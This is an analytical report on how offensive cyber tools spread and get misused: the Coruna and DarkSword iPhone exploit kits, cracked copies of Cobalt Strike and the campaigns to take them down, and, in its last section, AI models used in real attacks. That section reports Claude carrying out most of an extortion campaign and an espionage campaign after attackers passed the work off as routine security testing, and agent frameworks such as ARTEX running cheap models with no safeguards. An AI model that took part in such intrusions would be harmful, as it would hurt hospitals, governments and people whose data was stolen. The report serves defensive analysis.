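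The criminals who used the kit last also exposed it. Google had captured only parts of it in February, but obtained the whole kit, including its internal name, after the criminals deployed it widely and in one instance left the code unprotected.

Google suspects that Coruna changed hands through a market in second-hand exploits. Press reports have linked the kit to Trenchant, and some evidence fits that link. iVerify, a phone security company, saw similarities to earlier tools from groups affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News (2026). The kit's documentation was in native English. Two of its exploits used flaws also exploited in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. Williams was selling to a Russian broker in the years before a suspected Russian group was found with Coruna.

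None of this establishes a link between Trenchant and Coruna. Other developers can reuse a known flaw, and prosecutors have not said which exploits Williams sold. Google also first saw Coruna being used by a surveillance vendor's customer, which a simple route from Trenchant through a Russian broker to Russian spies does not explain.

### DarkSword before the leak

DarkSword, a newer iPhone exploit kit, went from having several private users to being available to everyone within days, so it can serve as a before-and-after test. Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed it on 18 March 2026 in *The Proliferation of DarkSword*. The kit combined six flaws, three of them zero-days, and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7.

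Google had seen three groups of DarkSword users since November 2025. An unidentified group targeted people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat website. Google linked PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor, to attacks in Turkey in November and to another customer's attacks in Malaysia in January. The Russian group that had used Coruna was attacking Ukrainians with DarkSword by December and continued into March. Google thought other vendors or groups probably had the kit too.

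All three had adapted the same basic code. The version used in Saudi Arabia had mistakes that the other two lacked, and Google suggests that the developers may have sent it out early and corrected it for later users. DarkSword therefore seems to have been a product with several customers before anyone leaked it. Lookout (2026), a mobile security company that worked on the same investigation, considers DarkSword and Coruna proof of a second-hand market that supplies groups with fewer resources.

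The Russian group handled the tool carelessly. In *Inside DarkSword*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki report that the code they found still contained the developers' variable names and comments, which made it easy to read and copy.

### DarkSword after the leak

A version of the kit appeared on GitHub within a week. Android Authority's *A severe iPhone exploit is now public, and anyone can use it* (2026) reported the leak on 24 March, and Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) noted that attackers were soon using the kit more broadly. The leaked copy probably came from the Ukrainian campaign. *What Is DarkSword?* (2026), by the internet-scanning company Censys, found Russian comments in copies of the leaked kit and the address of a server that Google had tied to the Russian group.

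Apple had already fixed all six flaws. Pazukhin and Avraham report in *Three lessons from DarkSword* that the leaked version worked only on phones that had not been updated since 15 September 2025. Even so, VietNamNet reported that the leak put more than 200 million iPhones at risk, less than a quarter of the over one billion that Apple counted in use in 2021.

CyberScoop reported that experts disagreed about the danger, with some expecting mass attacks and others pointing to the strength of Apple's defences. TechRepublic's *New ‘DarkSword’ Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* warned that the leaked version removed many of the obstacles earlier users had faced. Defenders also benefited, because Pazukhin and Avraham could study the full source code of a government-grade tool, which is almost never possible.

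The evidence from the following eight months mostly supports the alarmed side.

| Measure | November 2025 to March 2026 | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Known users | Three groups or vendors | At least seven unrelated operators by July, probably eight |
| Known targets | People in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine | More than 47 countries in one campaign, which also used Coruna |
| Choice of victims | Mostly chosen by country or by customer | Often anyone with an outdated iPhone |
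| Infections | No count | 1.07 per 1,000 consumer scans, for all iPhone and Android spyware that iVerify detected |

On 30 July, Censys found 27 computers and 180 web addresses with signs of DarkSword. These totals are a poor measure of how many groups were involved. When Censys examined files from 100 addresses in April, two versions of the kit accounted for 63 of them, and it concluded that a single operator probably ran the cluster. Almost half of the addresses served none of the known core files. But a snapshot misses a lot because the operators kept moving. Five of the seven computers hosting one control panel on 30 July had not been hosting it a week earlier.

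Criminals then found ways to reach ordinary people. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) describes an operation that bought online advertisements and sent anyone who tapped on one to an attack page. Roshan and Stein tied more than 480 advertising domains to it between 12 May and 17 November. The operators also recorded which sales channel had brought in each stolen wallet, which suggests a business with partners to pay.

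Helme (2026), in *Abandoned Analytics Domain Funnels Store Visitors to DarkSword iPhone Exploits*, found another route, in which somebody re-registered a web address that a Czech start-up had let expire and sent visitors from online shops to pages that in one case included DarkSword. Parker (2026) explains in *Half-Click Attacks* that in November iVerify reported a variant in an Instagram advertisement that attacked while the user was scrolling.

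On 16 November an attacker altered scripts from the company Optimizely that ran on the websites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and the BBC. The code could load iPhone exploits, which Roshan and Stein identify as Coruna and DarkSword. But the firm that analysed the incident reported no iPhones taken over, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026).

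The best measure of infections comes from iVerify's free phone checks. The company scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices and found 1.07 infections per 1,000, or at least a couple of hundred in total. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of the detections, and commercial spyware for the rest. The rate can't be applied to all iPhones, because people who ask for a spyware check may be more worried or more careful than the average owner. iVerify also sells protection against these attacks.

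The original users also kept using DarkSword. In September 2026, Ukraine's communications security agency still listed it among the tools used against Ukrainians (Antoniuk, 2026, *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit*).

### How much of the change the leak caused

The rise from three known users to at least seven suggests that use of DarkSword grew, but Google and Censys counted differently. Google tracked groups it could recognise from their attacks, while Censys searched for traces of the kit across the internet. Google's disclosure also came within days of the leak. Once researchers knew what to look for, they would have found more DarkSword even if its use had stayed the same.

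Censys found that six of the kit's files were byte-for-byte identical wherever it could retrieve them, which shows that the new sites ran the leaked copy rather than something their operators had developed separately. This is stronger evidence than the timing, and it ties a large part of the later activity directly to the leak.

It is harder to know what would have happened if DarkSword had not leaked. Coruna had reached Chinese criminals by the end of 2025 without any known public posting, and the same Russian group had used both kits, so DarkSword might well have reached criminals the same way within months. If so, the leak's marginal effect was that criminals began using DarkSword sooner and that operators who could not have bought a private copy got access to it. Coruna, which attackers often used alongside DarkSword, also accounts for some of the increase. The Hacker News and Smalley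 both describe the two kits as leaked, so Coruna is no longer a clear example of a tool that stayed private.

Patch uptake is the weakest part of the record. The figure of more than 200 million exposed phones is from the time of the leak, and there is no matching figure for later months, so it is unknown how quickly owners updated. iVerify found fewer infections on company devices (0.7 per 1,000 scans) than on consumer devices (1.07), and credited enforced updates, detection software and network controls. The company rate is about a third lower, which is consistent with an effect of exposure, but the comparison can't separate the effect of updates from that of the other protections.

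By December, enough phones were still vulnerable to worry the makers of messaging apps. WhatsApp announced that it would require users on vulnerable versions of iOS to update, even where it had seen no sign of an attack (The Hacker News, *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS*, 2026). Days earlier, Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had warned that "iPhone users are being hacked on a massive scale". Neither company named the tools, which were probably Coruna and DarkSword, or gave a number of victims. WhatsApp's rule may also provide the missing evidence, because a sharp fall in infections while the leaked code stays online would mean that the number of exposed phones was the factor that changed.

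Patches may not end the problem, because criminals are extending the leaked tools. MoldyRoost's code chose among four kits according to the phone's version of iOS. One, GhostWave, reused part of DarkSword and was meant for phones patched against DarkSword. Another was meant for iOS versions between those that Coruna and DarkSword cover. The copy that Roshan and Stein found lacked key files for both kits, so it is not enough to tell whether either works.

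### What differed between the cases

| Case | What got out | State of the patch at the time | Known use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, 2015 | Working exploits with instructions, to everyone | None at first, then three days for the first flaw | Several exploit kits within days |
| Vault 7, 2017 | Mostly documents, to everyone | Mixed | Little |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | Working exploit, to everyone | One month old | WannaCry and part of NotPetya |
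| Williams, 2022 to 2025 | At least eight components, to one broker | Unknown | Unknown |
| Coruna, 2025 | Whole kit, to at least two further groups | About 18 months old by summer 2025 | Mass theft from iPhone users |
| DarkSword, 2026 | Readable working code, to everyone | All flaws fixed | At least seven operators by July |

The cases differ most clearly in whether the leak or resale included ready-to-use code. Every leak or resale of a working tool that researchers could trace led to wider attacks, while the one leak of mainly documents led to few attacks. But the sample is tiny and open to selection bias.

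Whether a patch existed is a much poorer guide to the damage. EternalBlue did the most harm, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month before the leak. The Flash exploits leaked before a patch existed, yet nobody has attributed comparable losses to them. The damage depended on how many machines remained unpatched and whether the tool could reach them without their owners doing anything. Adobe could send its update to most Flash users quickly, and Mozilla blocked vulnerable versions of Flash in Firefox within days. Hospitals and shipping companies took far longer to update thousands of Windows computers.

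Who received a tool mattered as much as how many people received it. One criminal group did more visible damage with Coruna than Buckeye did with tools derived from the NSA's. A public leak almost guarantees that some recipients will be criminals, whereas after a private sale that depends on the buyer, who can resell the tool.

Insiders took tools from the CIA and Trenchant, and an intruder stole Hacking Team's tools from its servers. Buckeye probably copied NSA tools from an attack, and the DarkSword leak probably began with a copy that the Russian group had sent to its victims' phones. Better vetting and network security can reduce theft by insiders and intruders, but they don't prevent copying from attacks, because using an exploit against a device gives the device's owner, or a researcher watching the network, a chance to capture it.

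## Observed use of open-source and cracked hacking tools

Intelligence agencies and surveillance vendors build tools such as EternalBlue and Pegasus to break into other people's devices. Many attackers instead use offensive security tools, which are made for authorised testing. Companies hire testers, often called red teams, to imitate an intruder and report how far they got. Both testers and criminals who plan to lock a company's files need software to control the machines they have entered.

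Metasploit and Sliver are free and open-source, although Rapid7, which maintains Metasploit, also sells an extended version. Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel are commercial products. All four do roughly similar jobs, so comparing them separates the effect of release mode from that of capability better than the spyware cases do.

### The dispute over free tools

In *VB2020* (2020), Paul Litvak of the Israeli security company Intezer set out the arguments for and against publishing free hacking tools. Supporters say that it educates defenders, gives testers up-to-date tools and attracts newcomers to an industry short of trained people. A company can also run a free tool against its own network to see whether its defences detect it. Critics reply that attackers get the same tools for free, instead of having to spend their own time and money developing them.

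TechRadar's critical opinion piece *Security community tools help intruders* argues that published tools give any attacker abilities that only a few once had. It says asking researchers to keep their work private is pointless, and instead asks them to release detection advice with each new tool.

As with the disclosure of software flaws, the answer depends on how much each side gains. Litvak wrote that there was very little evidence for either view, despite years of debate.

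### Litvak's map of attackers' tools

Litvak looked for evidence by tracing published code inside malware. He wrote a program to identify what dozens of open-source libraries (reusable pieces of code) look like once built into finished software, then searched Intezer's malware database for matches. According to The Daily Swig (2020), the researchers checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had already attributed to particular groups. They added 29 script-based tools from existing reports, for a total of 109.

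Attackers of every skill level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, used the published code. The most popular projects were libraries that help malware hide in a computer's memory and programs that control a computer remotely. Litvak sorted the users into three tiers by skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often left incriminating traces in it. The middle tier, mainly criminals, adapted the code to their needs. The most skilled blended it into their own tools or used public frameworks sparingly.

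Different users adopted public tools for different reasons. Litvak thought criminals had the stronger reason, because they have less money than governments to develop their own. Turla, a Russian espionage group, had used Metasploit for two years in the first stage of its attacks. Anyone can use Metasploit, so defenders who caught an attack at that stage could not tell from the tool who was behind it. Turla could presumably have written its own tool, but that would have been easier to trace.

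The map also supports an argument for publication. Published code leaves a recognisable pattern in any malware that contains it. In June 2020, Intezer used one library's pattern to find many almost undetected samples from Lazarus, a North Korean group. Litvak remained ambivalent and doubted the benefits of publishing complete frameworks and remote-control programs, because they give an intruder everything needed for an attack.

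Litvak's method could find only open-source code, so the map cannot show whether attackers preferred open tools to closed ones. The map also covers only groups that security companies had already caught and named. A link on the map means that a group used a tool at least once. It does not show how many people the group attacked or whether the group needed the tool to attack them.

### Counting control servers

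Another way to measure use is to count control servers, the computers from which attackers or testers direct the machines they have entered. The security company Recorded Future scans the internet for the traces that particular tools leave on them. Its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* describes over 10,000 servers running more than 80 kinds of malware and testing tools. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that the largest totals were 1,441 for Cobalt Strike and 1,122 for Metasploit, together about a quarter of the servers. Open-source tools accounted for over 40% of all detections.

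Some of these servers belonged to authorised testers. Amazon hosted 471 of the servers, including 167 that ran Cobalt Strike, and Recorded Future thought authorised testing was the most likely explanation for Cobalt Strike and Metasploit on the big hosting companies. The count also missed some attackers, because the Cobalt Strike total covered only installations with their original settings. The researchers found 393 more that common detection methods would have overlooked.

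The latest full-year counts are for 2025 and come from the British security company Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Both give each tool's share of the control servers running offensive security tools.

| Tool | How its maker supplies it | Bridewell, 2025 | Recorded Future, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | Sold to vetted buyers | 38.4% (3,944 servers) | More than half |
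| Sliver | Free | 23.2% (2,381 servers) | Less than Metasploit |
| Metasploit | Free, with a paid version | 11.0% | More than 10% |
| Brute Ratel | Sold, but copies have leaked | 3.1% (315 servers) | In the top twenty |

The paid product comes first in both counts, with several times as many servers as Metasploit. But the two companies disagree sharply about Sliver, and Recorded Future warns that it keeps adding detection methods, which makes its figures hard to compare between years. Server numbers can also jump for reasons unrelated to attacks. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, short-lived rise in December 2025 on the networks of one organisation that had appeared only seven months earlier.

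The 2020 and 2025 figures are not comparable, because Cobalt Strike's 13.5% in 2020 was a share of all the malicious servers found, including those running criminals' own malware, whereas the 2025 percentages exclude such malware. Comparing them would make Cobalt Strike appear to have become far more common, but evidence from actual break-ins suggests it became less common.

Criminals in related markets also show no consistent preference for open-source or closed tools. Five of the ten most common remote-control programs in Recorded Future's 2025 count were open-source. Among programs that steal passwords and other data, eight of the top ten were services that criminals rent from the developers. One advantage of renting over downloading a free tool is that the developer may also run the control servers, as the makers of the data stealer Lumma do.

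### How a vetted product became a criminal standard

Raphael Mudge developed Cobalt Strike in 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020. Fortra vets buyers, who must also follow usage restrictions and export controls. Pirated copies have nevertheless circulated since the mid-2010s, and Britain's National Crime Agency describes them as criminals' "go-to" tool for intrusions. Criminals are drawn to the same features as legitimate buyers. The legal versions come with training guides and videos, so people using pirated copies need little skill or money.

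In 2020 Recorded Future cited research by PwC and BlackBerry that found most of the Cobalt Strike installations they could examine were cracked or trial versions. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) reports that both criminals after money and attackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran had used cracked copies.

Victims included the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service, where, according to Microsoft, the attackers hijacked more than 80% of the IT system. Microsoft also links the types of ransomware associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike, because a gang that sometimes uses it may not use it every time.

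Brute Ratel shows that a leak alone doesn't make a tool popular with criminals. Like Cobalt Strike, it is a closed commercial product whose copies have circulated on criminal forums, but the security company Sophos found that criminals used it extremely rarely. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's lead to factors including its leaked source code, ease of use, wide range of functions and attackers' long familiarity with it. Criminals had years to learn Cobalt Strike and teach it to each other before Brute Ratel copies leaked.

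### The campaign against cracked copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers that criminals ran with cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take the servers offline. The case rested partly on a copyright claim, since the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft said at the time that it fully expected the criminals to try to recover.

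Police joined the effort on a larger scale in June 2024, when the National Crime Agency and its partners, including the FBI and forces from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, acted in one week against 690 servers at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the servers (86%) were offline.

Fortra reported the 80% fall in unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in March 2025. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that the partners had seized more than 200 web domains and that servers were being taken down within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide. In 2020 the average control server of any kind lasted about 55 days, counted from its creation rather than its detection. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but criminals probably had to replace Cobalt Strike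 servers more often than before.

Fortra kept selling Cobalt Strike to vetted buyers throughout, so the campaign restricted one access channel without changing the official release mode. Mandiant, a source outside Fortra, reports each year how often its investigations find BEACON, the part of Cobalt Strike that runs on a victim's machine. The shares below are from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*. The last column is a calculation of what the share would have been if it had halved every year after 2021.

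| Year | Investigations with BEACON | Steady halving from 2021 | Action against cracked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | | |
| 2021 | 28% | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | 14% | |
| 2023 | 10% | 7% | Court order in March |
| 2024 | 5% | 3.5% | Police operation in June |
| 2025 | 2% | 1.75% | |

BEACON's share fell by two thirds from 2022 to 2024, roughly the two years that Fortra measured, which makes a large fall in criminal use believable. But the steepest drop, 13 percentage points, came in 2022, before the court order, and the later figures stay close to the halving line. The campaign may have kept the decline going when it would otherwise have stopped. One year of decline before the order is too little to establish a trend, so Mandiant's record is not enough to tell whether the campaign had an effect.

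Changes in Mandiant's mix of cases explain only a little of the fall. Financially motivated attacks fell from 35% of its investigations in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Even if every BEACON case were of that kind, this change alone would have lowered BEACON's share from 5% to about 4.3%, but the share fell to 2%. Better detection is another possible cause, since attackers have reason to drop a tool that most security software looks for.

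Server counts show a smaller decline than Fortra reported. Bridewell counted more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 and 3,944 in 2025, a fall of at least a third. However, its report also gives a 2025 total above 6,000, which would mean little or no fall. Recorded Future describes the 2025 decline in its own detections as slight. A smaller decline would be expected if many of the servers belong to licensed testers, whom the campaign did not target.

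The location of servers may also limit the effect of takedowns. China hosted 42% of the Cobalt Strike servers in Bridewell's 2025 count but only 5% of the Sliver servers, and Chinese police were not among the agency's named partners. Bridewell suggests that large Chinese cloud companies continue to offer attackers scale and continuity. In September 2026 Recorded Future (2026) still named BEACON, along with data-stealing programs, as the malware most often associated with intruders' activity after they exploit a flaw.

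### Did attackers switch tools?

Sliver is the obvious free replacement for Cobalt Strike among criminals. Recorded Future's *2021 Adversary Infrastructure Report* found minimal adoption of Sliver and other newer frameworks, but Sliver made up about 15% of the servers in Bridewell's count by 2024 and 23% in 2025. Ransomware groups such as Nitrogen and HellCat were using it.

Most of the rise in Sliver's share from 15% to 23% comes from a fall in the total number of servers. Bridewell counted more than 15,000 servers in 2024 and 10,272 in 2025. Fifteen per cent of 15,000 is 2,250, so Sliver's total of 2,381 in 2025 was at most about 6% higher. Over the same year, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by more than 2,000, if the lower of Bridewell's two figures is correct. Sliver servers that Bridewell could detect can therefore have replaced few of the lost Cobalt Strike servers, though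 some attackers may have hidden theirs better.

Records of break-ins support the same conclusion. Sophos found Cobalt Strike in 8% of incidents and nearly 11% of ransomware cases, significantly less often than in 2023, but it found Sliver and Metasploit even less often. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the most common malware of any kind appeared in only 3.2% of cases. Sliver was not among the eight most common, the last four of which appeared in 1.2% each. BEACON's share had fallen by 26 percentage points since 2021, and no single tool had replaced more than a small part of it.

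Attackers seem to have diversified instead. Mandiant found 224 kinds of malware in its 2025 investigations, up from 205 the year before. Some intruders also rely on programs already on the victim's computer. Newsline reports that Sophos, in nearly 200 cases from the first half of 2024, saw abuse of trusted Windows programs rise by 51% compared with 2023 and by 83% since 2021. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes both criminals and spies using built-in functions and legitimate tools to avoid detection. An attacker who switches to these no longer needs the tools that testers publish.

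New free frameworks also continue to appear. Bridewell began tracking one, AdaptixC2, in 2025, and found more AdaptixC2 servers than Brute Ratel servers in each of the last three months of the year (93 against 63 in December). AdaptixC2's users included the ransomware group Akira, whose ransomware was the second most common malware in Mandiant's investigations that year. Because Bridewell's detection rule was new, it is unclear how much of the apparent growth in AdaptixC2 servers happened in 2025.

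The market for data-stealing programs suggests how substitution can work after a takedown. In May 2025 Microsoft and police in several countries disrupted Lumma. Recorded Future found that Lumma's operators moved to other hosting companies and that Lumma remained the most common data stealer of the year by number of servers, while rivals such as Vidar partly filled the gap. Bridewell's count included little Lumma, but it also showed growth in one program offsetting a fall in another. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) had already concluded that police action often has only a temporary effect.

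This evidence doesn't show whether the number of attacks fell. Mandiant's percentages are shares of the cases that clients brought to it, so they would stay the same if attacks of every kind doubled. The drop in money-motivated cases from 35% to 30% could reflect fewer such attacks or more spying. A better test would compare victim numbers after March 2023 between gangs that had relied on cracked Cobalt Strike and gangs that had never used it.

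The takedowns would still have some value even with full substitution. Removing a control server during an attack cuts the criminals off from machines they have already infected, which may save that victim. The criminals must then pay for new servers and perhaps learn a new tool, which would delay further attacks.

### The base-rate trap

A tool can appear in a large share of attacks without having caused any of them. Attackers abused Remote Desktop, a Windows program for using a computer from elsewhere, in 89% of the Sophos cases that Newsline describes, while Cobalt Strike's BEACON never appeared in more than 28% of Mandiant's investigations. This difference does not mean that Remote Desktop caused three times as many attacks as Cobalt Strike. It appears so often largely because it is on so many computers, and an intruder who found it missing would usually try something else.

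A tool's share of attacks gives only an upper limit on what removing it could prevent:

attacks prevented = attacks that used the tool × share of those attackers who would have given up without it

At Mandiant's 2021 share, 280 of every 1,000 break-ins would involve Cobalt Strike. If all 280 attackers would have given up without it, removing the tool would have prevented 28% of the break-ins. If nine in ten would have switched to an equally effective tool and the rest had given up, removing it would have prevented 28 break-ins, or 2.8%.

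Server counts can also mislead because some of the servers belong to testers, not attackers. Suppose 4,000 servers run a paid tool and a quarter belong to attackers, while 2,000 run a free tool and three quarters belong to attackers. The paid tool has twice as many servers but only 1,000 hostile ones, against 1,500 for the free tool. Recorded Future thinks that most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, but it gives no proportions. The table of 2025 counts therefore shows that a vetted product can be the most widely deployed, but not that it is the most widely abused.

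Attackers' ability to switch tools does not show that publishing them is harmless. They can switch from Cobalt Strike partly because Sliver, Metasploit and AdaptixC2 are free. Withdrawing any one of these would prevent little crime because the others would remain, but if none of them had ever existed, the effect might have been much larger.

The share who would give up also depends on skill. The National Crime Agency says illegal copies of Cobalt Strike let people with little or no technical expertise launch damaging attacks. These people resemble the bottom tier in Litvak's study, who copied code they didn't understand and, unlike Turla, could hardly have written their own. Takedowns should therefore deter novices more than states or experienced gangs. But attackers already use AI tools to develop malware, and these tools may make it easier for novices to replace what they lose.

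## Records of AI models used in hacking

A novice who loses access to a tool like Cobalt Strike can now ask an AI model to write a replacement. Since 2026, free software has also let AI models carry out much of a break-in themselves. Evidence about these attacks comes from companies that run AI models, investigators who get hold of attackers' computers, and government agencies that help victims.

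Some attackers open an ordinary account to use an AI model. Others steal an API key, a password-like code that lets a program use a paid AI service at the account holder's expense. Others get access from resellers, who have bought or stolen it. With open-weight models, attackers can also run a copy privately or pay one of many companies to host it.

| When | Attackers | Model | Access channel | Reported harm |
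|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | A criminal extortionist | Claude | Account | At least 17 organisations |
| Mid-2025 | Russian military intelligence hackers | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | Hosting service, probably with stolen keys | Ukrainian government targets, no count |
| September 2025 | A Chinese state group | Claude | Accounts, under a false pretext | About 30 targets, a few broken into |
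| January to February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | Claude and DeepSeek (open-weight) | Commercial services | More than 600 firewalls |
| By November 2026 | Criminals attacking South Korean finance | Not published | ARTEX, a free attack program | Data on about 67,000 people |
| By November 2026 | China-linked groups | Various | Stolen keys | Further stolen keys, no count |

### Attacks through commercial services

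Anthropic described the extortion case in August 2025. The criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, against targets including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break in, chose which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built an automated check for similar behaviour, but by then the criminal had reached at least 17 organisations.

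The espionage campaign a month later relied more heavily on the model. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, a human operator supplied the targets and general direction, and Claude probed several targets at once. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reports that the hackers had to convince Claude it was doing a routine security test. Claude also made mistakes, such as overstating its findings and inventing passwords that did not work.

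Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days working out its extent, closed accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused people behind such reports of scaring the public so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. But the case is weak evidence against open models, because the attackers used a closed one.

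Amazon reported the firewall campaign in February 2026. Over about five weeks, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries with the help of commercial AI services. The attackers looked for firewalls with weak passwords and management pages open to the internet, so they did not need any flaw in the product. When a network was well defended, they usually moved on to an easier one. Amazon judged that they had limited skills and that AI had let them work at a scale that once would have taken a larger team. An independent researcher who examined files on an exposed server found that the attackers had used both Claude and DeepSeek.

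This case supports two of the explanations. AI gave unskilled people more capability, but they could use it only against systems whose owners had not secured them.

### Open-weight models in live attacks

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware that queried an AI model while it ran, and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for gathering information and copying documents.

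APT28 used a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, probably with stolen keys, rather than running the model on its own machines, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access. The same Google report describes PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that also relied on a hosted model, Google's closed Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Qwen's public weights made little practical difference to APT28's attack, although APT28 could have moved to another host or a private copy if Hugging Face had stopped it.

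ARTEX, a free, open-source program for security testing, involved open models on a much larger scale. Its AI agents receive a goal in ordinary language, choose the steps and run the tools. ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user must connect one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July 2026 and its first malicious use to August at the latest. Some attackers went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and the FBI says people with minimal technical expertise could run complex attacks on several targets at once.

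The victims included South Korean financial institutions, from which criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked Chinese state-backed hackers to an ARTEX attack on ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. The damage from that attack is unclear, because the FBI's alert says it enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream customers, while a reprint in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. The reprint's wording is safer to rely on, since an attempted sign-in may have failed.

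The FBI alert is unusual in naming the models that attackers preferred. ARTEX works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Grok, but the attackers' own copies mostly ran Chinese models, most often DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI says attackers preferred them because they were capable enough, they were cheap, and they had no observable safeguards when a user described the work as security testing.

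Only some of this preference has to do with open weights. DeepSeek also sells access through its own service, and a low price matters most to somebody who pays for each request. The FBI does not say how many attackers used DeepSeek's service, a reseller, another company's copy or their own computers. If most of them used DeepSeek's service, DeepSeek chose not to have safeguards and could have refused their requests or closed their accounts. If they ran private copies, no provider could have stopped them. Open weights make any action by DeepSeek less effective, because other companies can host the same model, but the FBI's evidence does not show that attackers needed a copy outside DeepSeek's control.

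In 2025, the attackers who handed most of the work to a model used Claude, one of the strongest available. A year later, cheaper open-weight models could do enough of the work for attackers to prefer them. One would expect this order if capability determines when models are misused and open-weight models follow closed ones after a delay. The Qwen case came early but doesn't conflict with this, since Qwen only had to write a few commands.

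### The rise since September 2026

AI-assisted attacks seem to have become common quite suddenly. In July 2026 Hemmen, an FBI official, told FedScoop that the bureau had not seen AI hacking tools "operationalized at scale", though it expected to. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

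Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* attributes the attacks to what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs like ARTEX that security testers built and attackers adopted. The agency blamed the frameworks' wide availability "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). ARTEX was the most prominent framework, but the NCSC named five others and expected particular tools to come and go.

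The NCSC listed open models and illegal resale as alternatives for attackers but gave no figures for how many used each. It also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside networks.

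On 5 December, the FBI broadened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October that used ARTEX and similar frameworks against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. (The FBI writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order.) The FBI advises organisations to make stolen credentials expire sooner and to cut off affected systems automatically, because attacks move too fast for staff to approve each step. It does not identify the attackers or give the number of victims. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving automated AI tools.

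Security companies saw the same increase. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), who work for the cloud security company Wiz, described explosive growth in successful attacks over the three weeks before 23 November. They had already linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms in October to the trend.

The timing suggests that ARTEX and similar software were the immediate cause. Capable models and stolen keys were available before the summer. June testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described suspected Chinese hackers already using an AI agent with open-source tools to probe Asian technology companies. Between July and September, a ready-made program appeared that anyone could connect to a cheap model. Exploit kits had similarly turned published exploit code, which took skill to use, into a product. But part of the measured rise may come from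 publicity, because victims knew what to look for and had a reason to report it after the FBI and the press described ARTEX.

The developer of ARTEX, a Chinese security engineer who denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, took the code off GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition stayed available. In *ARTEX*, Lake (2026) counted 1,465 computers with exposed control pages in early November. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), The Hacker News found 8,427 exposed control pages in records from 1 June to 24 November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

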